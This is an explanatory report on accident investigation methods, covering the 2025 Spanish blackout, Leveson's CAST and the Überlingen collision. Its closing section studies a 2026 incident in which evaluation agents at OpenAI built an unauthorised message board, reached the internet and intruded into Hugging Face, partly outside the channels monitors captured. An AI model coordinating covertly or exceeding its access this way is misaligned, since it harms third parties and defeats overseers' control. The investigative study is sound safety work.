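Voltage is like a pressure that drives current through the grid. Equipment tolerates only a narrow range, and relays disconnect it if the voltage goes too high. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between pieces of equipment many times a second without doing any work. Engineers call this flow reactive power, and voltage depends largely on it. Local voltage falls when devices absorb reactive power and rises when they supply it. Reactive power doesn't travel far, so operators have to balance it region by region.

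A long transmission line does both. In a simplified form of the equations given by Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, the reactive power that a line supplies is

B × V² − X × I²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are constants of the line. If the current halves, the absorption (the second term) falls to a quarter, while the supply stays the same. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage around it.

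Most wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the ordinary power they produced, an arrangement called a fixed power factor. At a typical power factor of 0.98, the proportion is about 20%. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they also absorb about 100 megavars (MVAr) less reactive power, and the voltage rises. This happens even if the voltage is already too high, because the proportion doesn't depend on voltage.

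### Spain, 28 April 2025

In the half hour before the blackout, power flows in Spain twice began to swing back and forth. The first oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08, came from a converter, a device that links a plant such as a solar farm to the grid. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was of a familiar kind in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the Spanish and French operators reduced Spain's exports and reconnected some internal lines. Both steps helped damp the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because lower exports meant less current and each reconnected line added reactive power.

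At 12:32 the voltage was still within limits. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbed. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Albustami and Taha note that this removed 165 MVAr of reactive power absorption, more than the earlier 500 MW reduction had. At 12:33:16 another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and a second later 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. Spain had lost 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds. Each disconnection protected one plant but raised the voltage for all the others. This is a feedback loop like the booksellers', except that each round took seconds instead of a day.

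The Spanish and Portuguese grids lost synchronism with the rest of Europe's at 12:33:19, and by 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected. Both countries' emergency plans worked as designed, but they were written for power shortages, so they cut off customers, whose equipment had also been absorbing reactive power.

The voltage on the main grid at Granada was 417.9 kilovolts (kV) just before the transformer disconnected, below even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. Either the voltage was higher on the plants' side of the transformer, where the grid operator had no reading, or the relay was too sensitive. The panel found both problems at various Spanish plants.

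### The root cause tree

The panel presented its conclusions as a root cause tree, with the blackout at the top and contributing factors branching below it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, includes a simplified version. The table lists its main branches, with details from Power Magazine. The last column is inferred from the panel's recommendations.

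| Branch | What the panel found | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Small safety margin | Spain let its 400 kV grid reach 435 kV at times. Generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. | Regulator, grid operator |
| Weak support from conventional power stations | Several large ones met the target for reactive power less than 75% of the time and paid no penalty. | Power companies, regulator |
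| No response from renewable plants | Spanish rules had them run at a fixed power factor. | Regulator |
| Manual shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) | Only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators needed time to switch on the rest. | Grid operator |
| Lightly loaded lines | The steps against the oscillations reduced flows, and so did the shutdown of many rooftop solar panels. | Grid operators, makers of solar equipment |
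| Disconnection of generators that absorbed reactive power | Many relay settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. | Plant owners |

Several of these factors are not faults. The operators succeeded in damping the oscillations, and renewable plants with a fixed power factor were following the rules. NASA's rule against successes in a fault tree would have excluded both, but the panel allowed any factor that helped raise the voltage. It handled the feedback loop by adding a box for "further loss" of absorption. This works, but a reader has to know that the box stands for many rounds of the same process.

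The branches also interact. The voltage dipped at times during the oscillations, so operators switched off some shunt reactors. Minutes later they needed those reactors and had no time to switch them back on. The limits in the first row are another example. A ceiling of 435 kV may be tolerable for a grid, and it is reasonable to let a generator protect itself at 435 kV, but the two rules together leave no margin.

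When the report came out, Damian Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, called the blackout "a perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026), but most of the factors in the table were present every day. The panel noticed that they closely resembled the causes of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe, and it began its recommendations by amending two from that inquiry. Part of the difficulty was that nobody was looking for this kind of danger. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, but the official scale for grid incidents counts such an excess only after 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations did not count either, according to the part of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026).

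### Simulating a different 28 April

The panel used simulations to work out how much each branch of the tree mattered. It found that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, but that Spain would have fallen out of step with Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values", in a passage quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning at the same speed, which steadies a grid's frequency. Both results bear on a public argument about renewable energy, because many commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, and solar panels have none.

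These results rule out inertia as the explanation, but the number of conventional power stations running that day may still have mattered. Besides providing inertia, these stations can adjust their reactive power within moments. More of them might have kept the voltage down if they had responded better than the ones that were running.

Albustami and Taha independently reproduced the mechanism in a model with 2,000 connection points. Their method predicts which relays will disconnect after a given event, and it identified the event that starts the cascade. The result confirms that such a cascade is physically possible, but the model is not a copy of the Spanish grid, so it cannot establish whether each step happened that way in Spain. They also note how little time people had. According to the panel, manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only automatic devices could have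 limited the voltage.

### How the panel worked

ENTSO-E set up the panel two weeks after the blackout, as European law requires. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists the panel's members and its 16 meetings. The 49 members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, and the two leaders worked for operators in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and its Portuguese and French counterparts each had a seat, and the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, had three.

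The panel published a factual report on 3 October 2025 and its findings on causes on 20 March 2026. Gouverneur explained in a presentation on the factual report that it deliberately left out analysis, root causes and recommendations. Separating the facts from the causes helps because companies that disagree about blame can still correct each other's timestamps. The panel also left national authorities to allocate liability, whereas the 2003 task force named the organisations at fault and listed the reliability standards they had violated.

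Evidence was the panel's weak point. Portugal and France supplied their data on time, according to Modern Power Systems, but several Spanish generating companies and local network operators did not, and some information was still missing when the factual report appeared. Some of it never arrived. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that it could not identify why certain generators had disconnected before the blackout. The owners all gave the same reason, that they had no fault records. Perhaps that was true in every case, but a company whose relay was set wrongly would have had a motive to give the same answer, and the panel had no means of telling the difference. (What powers such a panel should have is a separate question.)

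Clocks were a problem again, 22 years after Ohio. Many events took place within a few seconds, and some records weren't accurate enough to put them in order. The panel warned that its list of events might be incomplete. According to Digital Substation, there were also too few high-resolution monitors to reconstruct the oscillations fully.

The panel recommended automatic shunt reactors, voltage control by renewable plants, checks on relay settings, and a permanent arrangement for sharing data so that future investigators would not have to negotiate with each company's lawyers. It described these recommendations as voluntary. The 2003 task force made 46 recommendations, the first of which was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress passed a law doing this in 2005.

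### Did each explanation follow its author's interests?

There were already three other accounts of the Spanish blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025) stressed in its June 2025 account that its planning for the day had assumed every power station would meet its legal obligations. Its parent company, Redeia, blamed stations that had failed to help control the voltage. The large power companies blamed Red Eléctrica's planning. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that they still did in June 2026, when the president of their association, Aelec, said that Red Eléctrica had run the grid with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and had ignored repeated warnings about voltage.

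The government's committee, which also reported in June 2025, blamed Red Eléctrica for scheduling too little capacity to control voltage, power stations for not doing their part to control it, and some plants for disconnecting improperly. The journalist Sanchez Molina thinks the panel's account largely agrees with the committee's.

So Red Eléctrica and the power companies did follow their interests, each blaming causes that the other side controlled. That doesn't make their explanations false, since the panel's tree includes both poor support from conventional stations and the slow manual reactors. But each side played down its own part. The power companies said little about relay settings, and Red Eléctrica said little about its own reactors and schedule. Investigators can use such accounts to form hypotheses about other parties, but they are poor evidence about the party that wrote them.

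The government also had an interest in the findings, since it had promoted renewable energy and owned a fifth of Redeia. Its account is more credible because it criticised Red Eléctrica and because a mostly foreign panel later reached similar conclusions. According to The Sun (Malaysia), the power companies objected that the panel included Spanish grid operators, and Cortinas replied that it needed their expertise and was too broad for any one operator to dominate. That answers the objection about Red Eléctrica, but grid operators as a group may have been inclined to scrutinise generators more closely than themselves. The regulators on the panel had no such motive, though the CNMC had a different reason for bias because some of the rules in the tree were Spanish regulations.

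Spain has begun to assign liability separately. By December 2026 the CNMC had opened cases of "very serious" infringement against Redeia and Iberdrola, among others. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator regarded Red Eléctrica as responsible for the blackout. The first fines the CNMC prepared were for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000 (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). It expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. The parties mostly agree on the order of events but disagree about who should have acted differently, which measurements cannot settle.

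### What physics supplies

Both inquiries built a timeline, tested it with simulations, organised the causes, and addressed recommendations to whoever controlled each one. An inquiry into a failure among AI agents could follow the same stages, but physical laws made each stage easier for the blackout investigators.

Energy on a grid has to balance, so if a solar plant disconnects and nobody records it, the loss still affects the flows and frequency that other companies measure. This let the panel estimate losses in parts of the grid that operators could not observe. Messages between agents don't have to balance in this way, so an investigator may never suspect that an unrecorded message existed. The timing of events is also harder to reconstruct for agents. A grid disturbance reaches many recorders at almost the same moment, so investigators can line up the records even when the clocks are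 wrong. Agents' logs share no such signal, although a reply must at least come after the message it answers.

Physical laws also let engineers calculate counterfactuals, such as how a line would have behaved with half the current. Nobody has equations that predict how a language model would have answered a slightly different message. Investigators have to run the model again, and it may answer the same message differently each time.

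Even on a grid, physics can explain only part of a failure. Investigators could use it to establish that a Spanish plant had disconnected and how much power was lost with it, but they could not tell why without the fault record. Nor could they use it to explain why FirstEnergy's alarm program had stalled in Ohio. Engineers at General Electric, which had supplied the software, searched millions of lines of code and did not find the cause until about eight weeks after the blackout. Within a window of milliseconds, two processes could write to the same piece of memory at once, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Utilities had run the software for more than three million hours without encountering this fault. To reproduce it, the engineers had to feed the program alarms while adding artificial delays that kept the window open long enough for the two processes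 to collide.

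## How does systems-theoretic accident analysis look for causes?

The fault in FirstEnergy's software explains why the alarms stopped in 2003, but not why the operators worked for almost an hour and a half without noticing. To explain that, an investigator has to ask what the operators were supposed to control, what they believed about it, and what information reached them. Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, is built around these questions.

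### Safety as control

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a set of constraints on how a system may behave, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. These constraints are enforced by controllers, which may be people, programs, a company's management or regulators. Each controller sends commands to the process below it, receives feedback, and chooses its next command using a process model, its picture of the state of that process. In a person this model is a belief, and in software it may be the values of a few variables. The control structure is the map of all these loops of commands and feedback.

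An accident happens when the control structure fails to enforce a constraint. This can happen because a part breaks or because a process model doesn't match reality. The model may have been wrong from the start, or the feedback may have been wrong, late or missing.

Sassofia's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2024) lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe command, give a potentially safe command too early or too late, or stop a command too soon or apply it too long. In a method called STPA, engineers check every command in the control structure against this list to find hazards before an accident. CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, is the method for investigating an accident afterwards.

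Leveson's example is an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. Operators were warming up a reactor when an unexpected chemical reaction began to produce gas. A protective system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose until the reactor burst. Every protective device had worked as designed. Operators and designers believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid used for warming, as tests had once shown. The catalyst's composition had changed since then, and nobody had repeated the tests.

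### Überlingen: the events

Leveson published a handbook on CAST in 2019. Red Hat, a software company that recommends the method for investigating service outages, lists five steps: assemble basic information, model the control structure, analyse each component, identify flaws in the control structure, and create an improvement programme. The collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 illustrates each step. The facts come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

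The analyst first establishes the loss, the violated constraint, and the order of events. A Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing cargo plane from Bergamo were flying at 36,000 feet on routes that crossed. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them at least seven nautical miles apart. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a device that tracks other aircraft by radio and tells the crew aloud to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. The two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

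At 21:34:49 UTC the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet. Seven seconds later, as the controller finished speaking, TCAS issued "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing. Both crews descended. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board.

Either command alone would have kept the aircraft apart, but the combination was fatal. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed well below a Boeing that had stayed level. At the rate of descent that TCAS first specified, the Boeing would have been about 700 feet below a Tupolev that had stayed level.

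### Überlingen: the control structure

The second step is to draw the control structure. At the bottom, the pilots control the aircraft. Two controllers above them can command a change of height. The person in Zurich does this by radio, and TCAS does it by a synthetic voice in the cockpit. The person in Zurich receives feedback from radar, automatic conflict alerts, pilots' reports and telephone calls from neighbouring centres. TCAS receives the other aircraft's height and position. One level up, the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide sets rosters and procedures, and the airlines write manuals and train crews. National authorities oversee these companies, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for everyone.

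The drawing has no line from TCAS to the controller in Zurich. TCAS could in principle transmit its commands to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that function, so the controller could learn of a command only if a pilot reported it.

In the third step, the analyst asks why each controller's actions seemed right to it at the time. The table lists the controllers' process models, meaning what they believed about the system they were controlling. Some of these are inferences, because there are few records of what controllers believed.

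| Controller | Process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich controller | The Boeing would stay level, so the Tupolev could pass beneath it. | The Boeing crew's report of a "TCAS descent", which the controller did not hear |
| Tupolev crew | Zurich could see the traffic and was guiding them clear of it. | The command that TCAS had given the Boeing |
| Boeing crew | Following TCAS would separate the two aircraft. | Any reply to their report |
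| TCAS units | Each crew would follow its command. | The controller's instruction, which TCAS had no means of receiving |
| Controllers in Karlsruhe | The aircraft were on course to collide, and Zurich had to act. | An answer from Zurich |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller then added to the confusion by describing the other aircraft as ahead to the right, when it was on the left. The Tupolev's operating manual supported following the controller, since it described lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow its commands. European guidance told pilots to follow TCAS if the two conflicted. One ICAO document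 warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command, and another left the decision to the pilot's best judgement.

The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, an arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. A delayed Airbus was approaching a nearby airport on a different radio frequency, so the controller had to move between two workstations. Technicians were changing the computer system that night, and their work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines. The written notice of this work did not explain that the alert would be off and did not mention the telephones. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

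Controllers in Karlsruhe had received their own alert more than two minutes before the collision. They tried to telephone Zurich eleven times. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach.

All four types of unsafe control action occurred that night. Karlsruhe's warning never reached anyone. The controller's first instruction came too late, with the aircraft about eight and a half miles apart and closing by a mile every five seconds. The second instruction to descend was unsafe in itself because TCAS had already commanded a climb. The Tupolev's crew continued the descent for too long.

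A search for a faulty part would have stopped at BFU's two "immediate causes", the late instruction and the crew's manoeuvre against TCAS. An analyst using CAST also asks who was supposed to decide which command took priority, why a controller had no direct way of knowing what TCAS had commanded, and why a rule prevented the people who had seen the danger in time from warning anybody. BFU answered some of these questions without using CAST, and named contradictory rules and Skyguide's night staffing as systemic causes. Good investigators can evidently reach such findings without CAST, but using it makes the search depend less on their thinking of the right question.

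### Überlingen: flaws in the structure and how to correct them

In the fourth step, analysts look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor coordination, unmanaged change and failure to learn. In its safety policy, published about eight months earlier, Skyguide promised to assess changes to its systems regularly. Yet the company let technicians remove a conflict alert and the telephone lines on the same night, with one controller on duty, and did not tell its neighbours.

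Aviation had also had an earlier warning. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS commanded that aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended, as they would at Überlingen. The pilots saw the danger and swerved in time, but the manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Japan's investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. The path from an incident to ICAO's rules and then to cockpits worldwide can be seen as a control loop. Its delay was more than 17 months, and no one was responsible for shortening it.

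In the fifth step, investigators address each change to someone who can make it and arrange to check whether it works. ICAO changed its rules in 2003 so that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. A complete set of changes would also cover Karlsruhe's rule on the emergency frequency and the link from TCAS to the ground.

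### AcciMap and FRAM

STAMP is one of four widely used systems methods, according to the review *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019). Two of the others, AcciMap and FRAM, would focus on different aspects of the same collision.

AcciMap, which Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, maps the factors that contributed to an accident on one page. The analyst places each factor on a level, with government at the top, then regulators, companies, managers and staff, and physical events at the bottom, and draws arrows to whatever it influenced. For Überlingen, one path would lead from ICAO's ambiguous wording to the Tupolev's manual and then to the instructor's decision. Another would lead from Skyguide's tolerance of solo night shifts to the late instruction. The map shows how decisions made years earlier and far away mattered. But because the arrows connect things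 that happened, an analyst can easily overlook something that was missing, such as a link between TCAS and the ground.

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describes activities rather than organisations or events. Each activity has six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The analyst works out how each activity varies in everyday work, then looks for ordinary variations that reinforce one another, which can happen without anyone making an error. At Überlingen, a FRAM analyst would concentrate on the seven seconds between the two commands. If the controller had spoken a minute earlier, the aircraft would have separated before TCAS was triggered. If he had spoken half a minute later, the Tupolev's crew might already have been climbing.

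FRAM also draws attention to the difference between work as people imagine it and work as they do it, which Hollnagel and Macleod discuss in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019). For example, Skyguide normally rostered two controllers for the night, but one went to rest when traffic was light.

### Do different analysts find the same causes?

Leveson's original article on STAMP, *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, called for a "less subjective understanding of why accidents occur". One way to test whether a method provides this is to have several people use it to analyze the same accident.

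Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four published analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, two made with AcciMap and two with STAMP. The causes in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, and those in the two AcciMap analyses by 38%. The overlap between analyses made with different methods was as low as 8%. With only two analyses for each method, the difference between 65% and 38% could easily be due to the analysts rather than the methods.

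A larger experiment is that of Hulme and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*. Thirty safety practitioners analysed the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber automated car in Arizona in 2018. They used AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, with an hour for each, and did it all again four weeks later. Hulme and colleagues counted the choices that two analyses shared (hits, H), those that appeared in only one of them (misses, M, and false alarms, F), and those that both had rejected (R). They combined these into a correlation:

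(H × R − F × M) ÷ √((H + F)(H + M)(R + F)(R + M))

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Hulme and colleagues regarded 0.8 as acceptable. When they compared ten of the more experienced practitioners with one another, the median score was 0.49 for CAST, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap. For example, two people who each sorted 17 factors into 14 places in a control structure would score 0.49 if they agreed on nine of the factors.

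People's second analyses also differed from their first, with agreement averaging 0.47 to 0.49 for all three methods. With AcciMap, people on average repeated only 36% of the links they had drawn between causes a month before. With CAST, people agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with their own earlier analyses. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from applying the categories inconsistently rather than from different opinions about the accident.

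The experiment was probably too easy in some respects and too hard in others. Hulme and colleagues supplied the contributing factors and, for CAST, a finished control structure, so they did not test whether analysts would find the same factors or draw the same structure. Analysts also had only 17 factors to place in CAST, compared with 37 in AcciMap. The task was harder than a real inquiry because only two of the thirty participants rated their expertise in STAMP and CAST as medium or high, and they lacked the team and many months that a real inquiry has. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme and colleagues, 2021) assessed accuracy rather than agreement by comparing practitioners' results with those of experts, and again found only weak to moderate correlations for all three methods.

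Most evidence that the systems approach finds problems other methods miss comes from people connected with it. Leveson describes a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant that had had a hydrogen fire. Before the plant opened, an experienced team had analysed it with HAZOP, a standard technique that considers how conditions such as flow and pressure could deviate from the design. Their 436 recommended actions did not cover the valve problem that contributed to the fire. A second team, which knew nothing about the fire, applied STPA to the same design information. Its recommendations would have prevented the fire, according to the study's abstract. The comparison was well designed, but it covers a single plant, and one of the study's four authors, John Thomas, wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. Thomas also worked with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on *Investigation of the Use of CAST* (2021),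 which found that the regulator's staff could learn CAST and identify causes that other teams had overlooked.

### Objections

CAST takes a lot of work and often ends with more questions. Leveson applied it to the published accident report on the Moerdijk explosion for a European comparison of methods, and the Joint Research Centre (2018) noted that the analysis left several dozen questions unanswered. She replies that the original investigators could have put such questions to the plant's designers and managers if they had taken a control view from the start. This is a reason to use CAST early, while people still remember what they were thinking, but not to use it every time. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Study on developments in accident investigation methods* (2008) recommended STAMP and FRAM for tightly coupled systems that are hard to understand, but concluded that simpler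 methods suited most of the incidents the nuclear industry investigates.

Another objection is that the findings can be too broad to test. Lecture slides on CAST from MIT OpenCourseWare list factors that are "almost always" present in accidents, including flawed management decisions, problems with safety culture and deficient regulation. Finding one of these factors again explains little. Skyguide's solo night shifts, for instance, had gone on for years without a collision. The best reply is to make the findings narrow enough to test. Instead of "poor coordination", a report could say that "controllers often learn of a TCAS command too late to avoid contradicting it", which investigators could test by comparing cockpit and radio recordings from other flights.

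CAST also doesn't rank causes. Its advocates regard this as a strength, because a ranking invites people to blame whoever comes first, and the same slides call blame "the enemy of safety". Leveson does argue that systemic causes deserve the most attention because they contribute to many different accidents. But CAST doesn't identify which change a regulator should make if it can make only one. Counterfactuals help with that choice. At Überlingen, a rule that pilots always obey TCAS would almost certainly have prevented the collision even if everything else had gone wrong as it did. A second controller would probably have prevented it too, but that depends on what that controller would have noticed. The panel that investigated the Spanish and Portuguese blackout used simulations to make similar comparisons.

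### Applications to AI

Work that applies these methods to AI is at an early stage. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute presented a project on AI incidents in SEI's *Applications of CAST to Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025). It aims to collect evidence about incidents, analyse the losses and apply systems theory to make AI safer. The project groups harms under headings such as harmful content, political or economic harm to society, and violations of rights. Those headings describe losses, which belong to CAST's first step, and two incidents under the same heading may have quite different control structures. (Ezell and co-authors have proposed a separate framework for incidents that involve AI agents.)

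In a 2025 technical report listed by MIT, Thomas, Kim and colleagues applied STPA to software that helps doctors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs make decisions. They found seven recurring weaknesses, including feedback that arrived late or went unused and clinical rules that had no owner. Organisations that deploy AI agents could easily have both problems. Leveson expects AI in industrial control to make it harder for human operators to supervise automation.

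The method suits some failures among agents well, such as Reid and colleagues' example of the substation that an agent called "stable". In STAMP's terms, ambiguous feedback gave the agent that wrote the public announcement a wrong process model. An analyst using CAST would then ask who was responsible for making the two agents' vocabularies match, and why no feedback about rising demand reached either agent before the substation failed.

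The third step is harder with AI agents than with people or ordinary software. Investigators can interview a pilot or read the variables of a conventional program, but a language model has no single variable that holds its picture of the situation. Its written reasoning offers some evidence but may leave out what determined its action.

### When nobody designed the control structure

Analysts using CAST compare what each controller was responsible for with what it did. If agents from different companies interact on the open internet, they may have no assigned responsibilities.

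Leveson argued in a 2019 white paper that the term "system-of-systems" is misleading and that STPA can handle the systems it refers to. The control structure at Überlingen was partly improvised. A Swiss company directed a Russian airliner and an aircraft registered in Bahrain through German airspace, and both aircraft carried an American device whose role the rules had never settled. Analysts could still draw the structure, and the gaps in it were among the most important findings. Similarly, a 2024 study of home and bedside medical tests in MIT's list identified "decentralized and missing oversight" as a systemic factor and recommended that regulators clarify who is responsible for what.

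The same approach works for the Amazon booksellers. A reasonable constraint is that two pricing programs must not drive each other's prices up without limit. Neither seller was responsible for enforcing it. Amazon could see both prices and reject them, so an analyst could recommend that Amazon enforce the constraint.

When two companies' agents deal with each other directly, there may be no organization like Amazon with authority over both, and so no one to receive a recommendation about how they interact. ICAO could settle the conflict between TCAS and controllers because nearly every country had already agreed to work through it. The control structure may also change during an episode. An agent can give another agent instructions for one task and take instructions from it for the next, so a single diagram would be wrong part of the time, and investigators would have to work out from the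 messages who was directing whom at each moment.

People may disagree about what the constraint should be, so someone has to decide whose losses count before the analysis can begin. Everyone involved in the Überlingen mid-air collision wanted the aircraft to stay apart. But if two competing companies' agents drive a price down until one company goes bankrupt, the customers and the surviving company may not think anything went wrong.

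## What happened when investigators examined 1,200 AI agents?

In July 2026 investigators had to explain the actions of a large group of agents that directed one another, although nobody had designed a control structure for them. During an internal evaluation at OpenAI, the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised shared channel and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each company held part of the evidence, and for about a week neither knew who had the rest.

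### How the two halves met

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events on their own servers, but they did not know which AI model was responsible or who was running it. They had first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. They then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the company's own computers. By their account, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

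On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later a security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. They found the link on 20 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, responders found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

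The two companies lacked the shared signal that blackout investigators have, so they relied on a few identifiers that appeared in both sets of records. OpenAI would presumably have reported the credentials anyway, but its staff already knew what the credentials might be part of because Hugging Face had gone public before it had an explanation.

### What OpenAI had already seen

The agents were using a message board before the intrusion. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant only to supply them with software. Late that month, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders found that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there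 was no need to stop the run.

The agents' activity overloaded the service, which went down on 4 July. Responders found a serious compromise, closed the security holes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which cleared the board. But the people leading the response did not know about the board or did not understand what it meant. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and by the next evening the agents had a new board.

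In Leveson's terms, the people who could have kept the evaluations switched off had a wrong process model, because information that colleagues already had did not reach them. FirstEnergy's operators had the same problem in 2003. The decision of 27 June is harder to explain this way, because those responders knew about the board. An analyst using CAST would ask what they thought the agents were using it for, and what would have counted as a reason to stop. OpenAI accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, and said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled them. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

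OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring system, which checks agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran the test, and an alert that reached people on 27 June didn't stop anything.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their findings appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning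 and collaboration*).

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the three investigators examined date from 7 July or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, which covered the models and instructions involved, what the agents did and why, whether they collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the evaluation itself had contributed. The investigators could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI had the right to remove any other non-public information from what they published.

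The investigators worked with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 traces. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. A trace, which the companies call a transcript, is the time-ordered record of what an agent received, wrote and did. These traces included the agents' written reasoning, and many were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even if the traces averaged only one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every working day would need more than 30 years to finish them.

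The three investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. It searched every trace for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them, wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and picked out passages for the investigators to read themselves. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and Wijk and colleagues valued it at about $400,000, or roughly $300 per trace. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

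### How much was missing?

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 traces and then some 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this selection left out, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board on their second visit and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the agent for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and concluded that the selection covered roughly 30% of the activity.

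On 3 August the three had given OpenAI the option of providing a broader set of records, but OpenAI preferred to use the existing ones because collecting more would take too long. After the test it supplied almost 1,200 traces, chosen only because the agent had used the board. Wijk and colleagues ran the test again and found the exact source of 93 messages out of 100 and a likely author for six more. One miss in 100 is consistent with up to about 5% of all messages having no source in the traces, so the final set was nearly complete.

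The test worked because the board and the traces recorded the same events separately. It is the closest equivalent in this case to the energy balance on a power grid. But the test can't detect agents that communicated only through other channels. Wijk and colleagues found some use of these channels, which they believe carried a small minority of the communication.

### From one agent to 1,200

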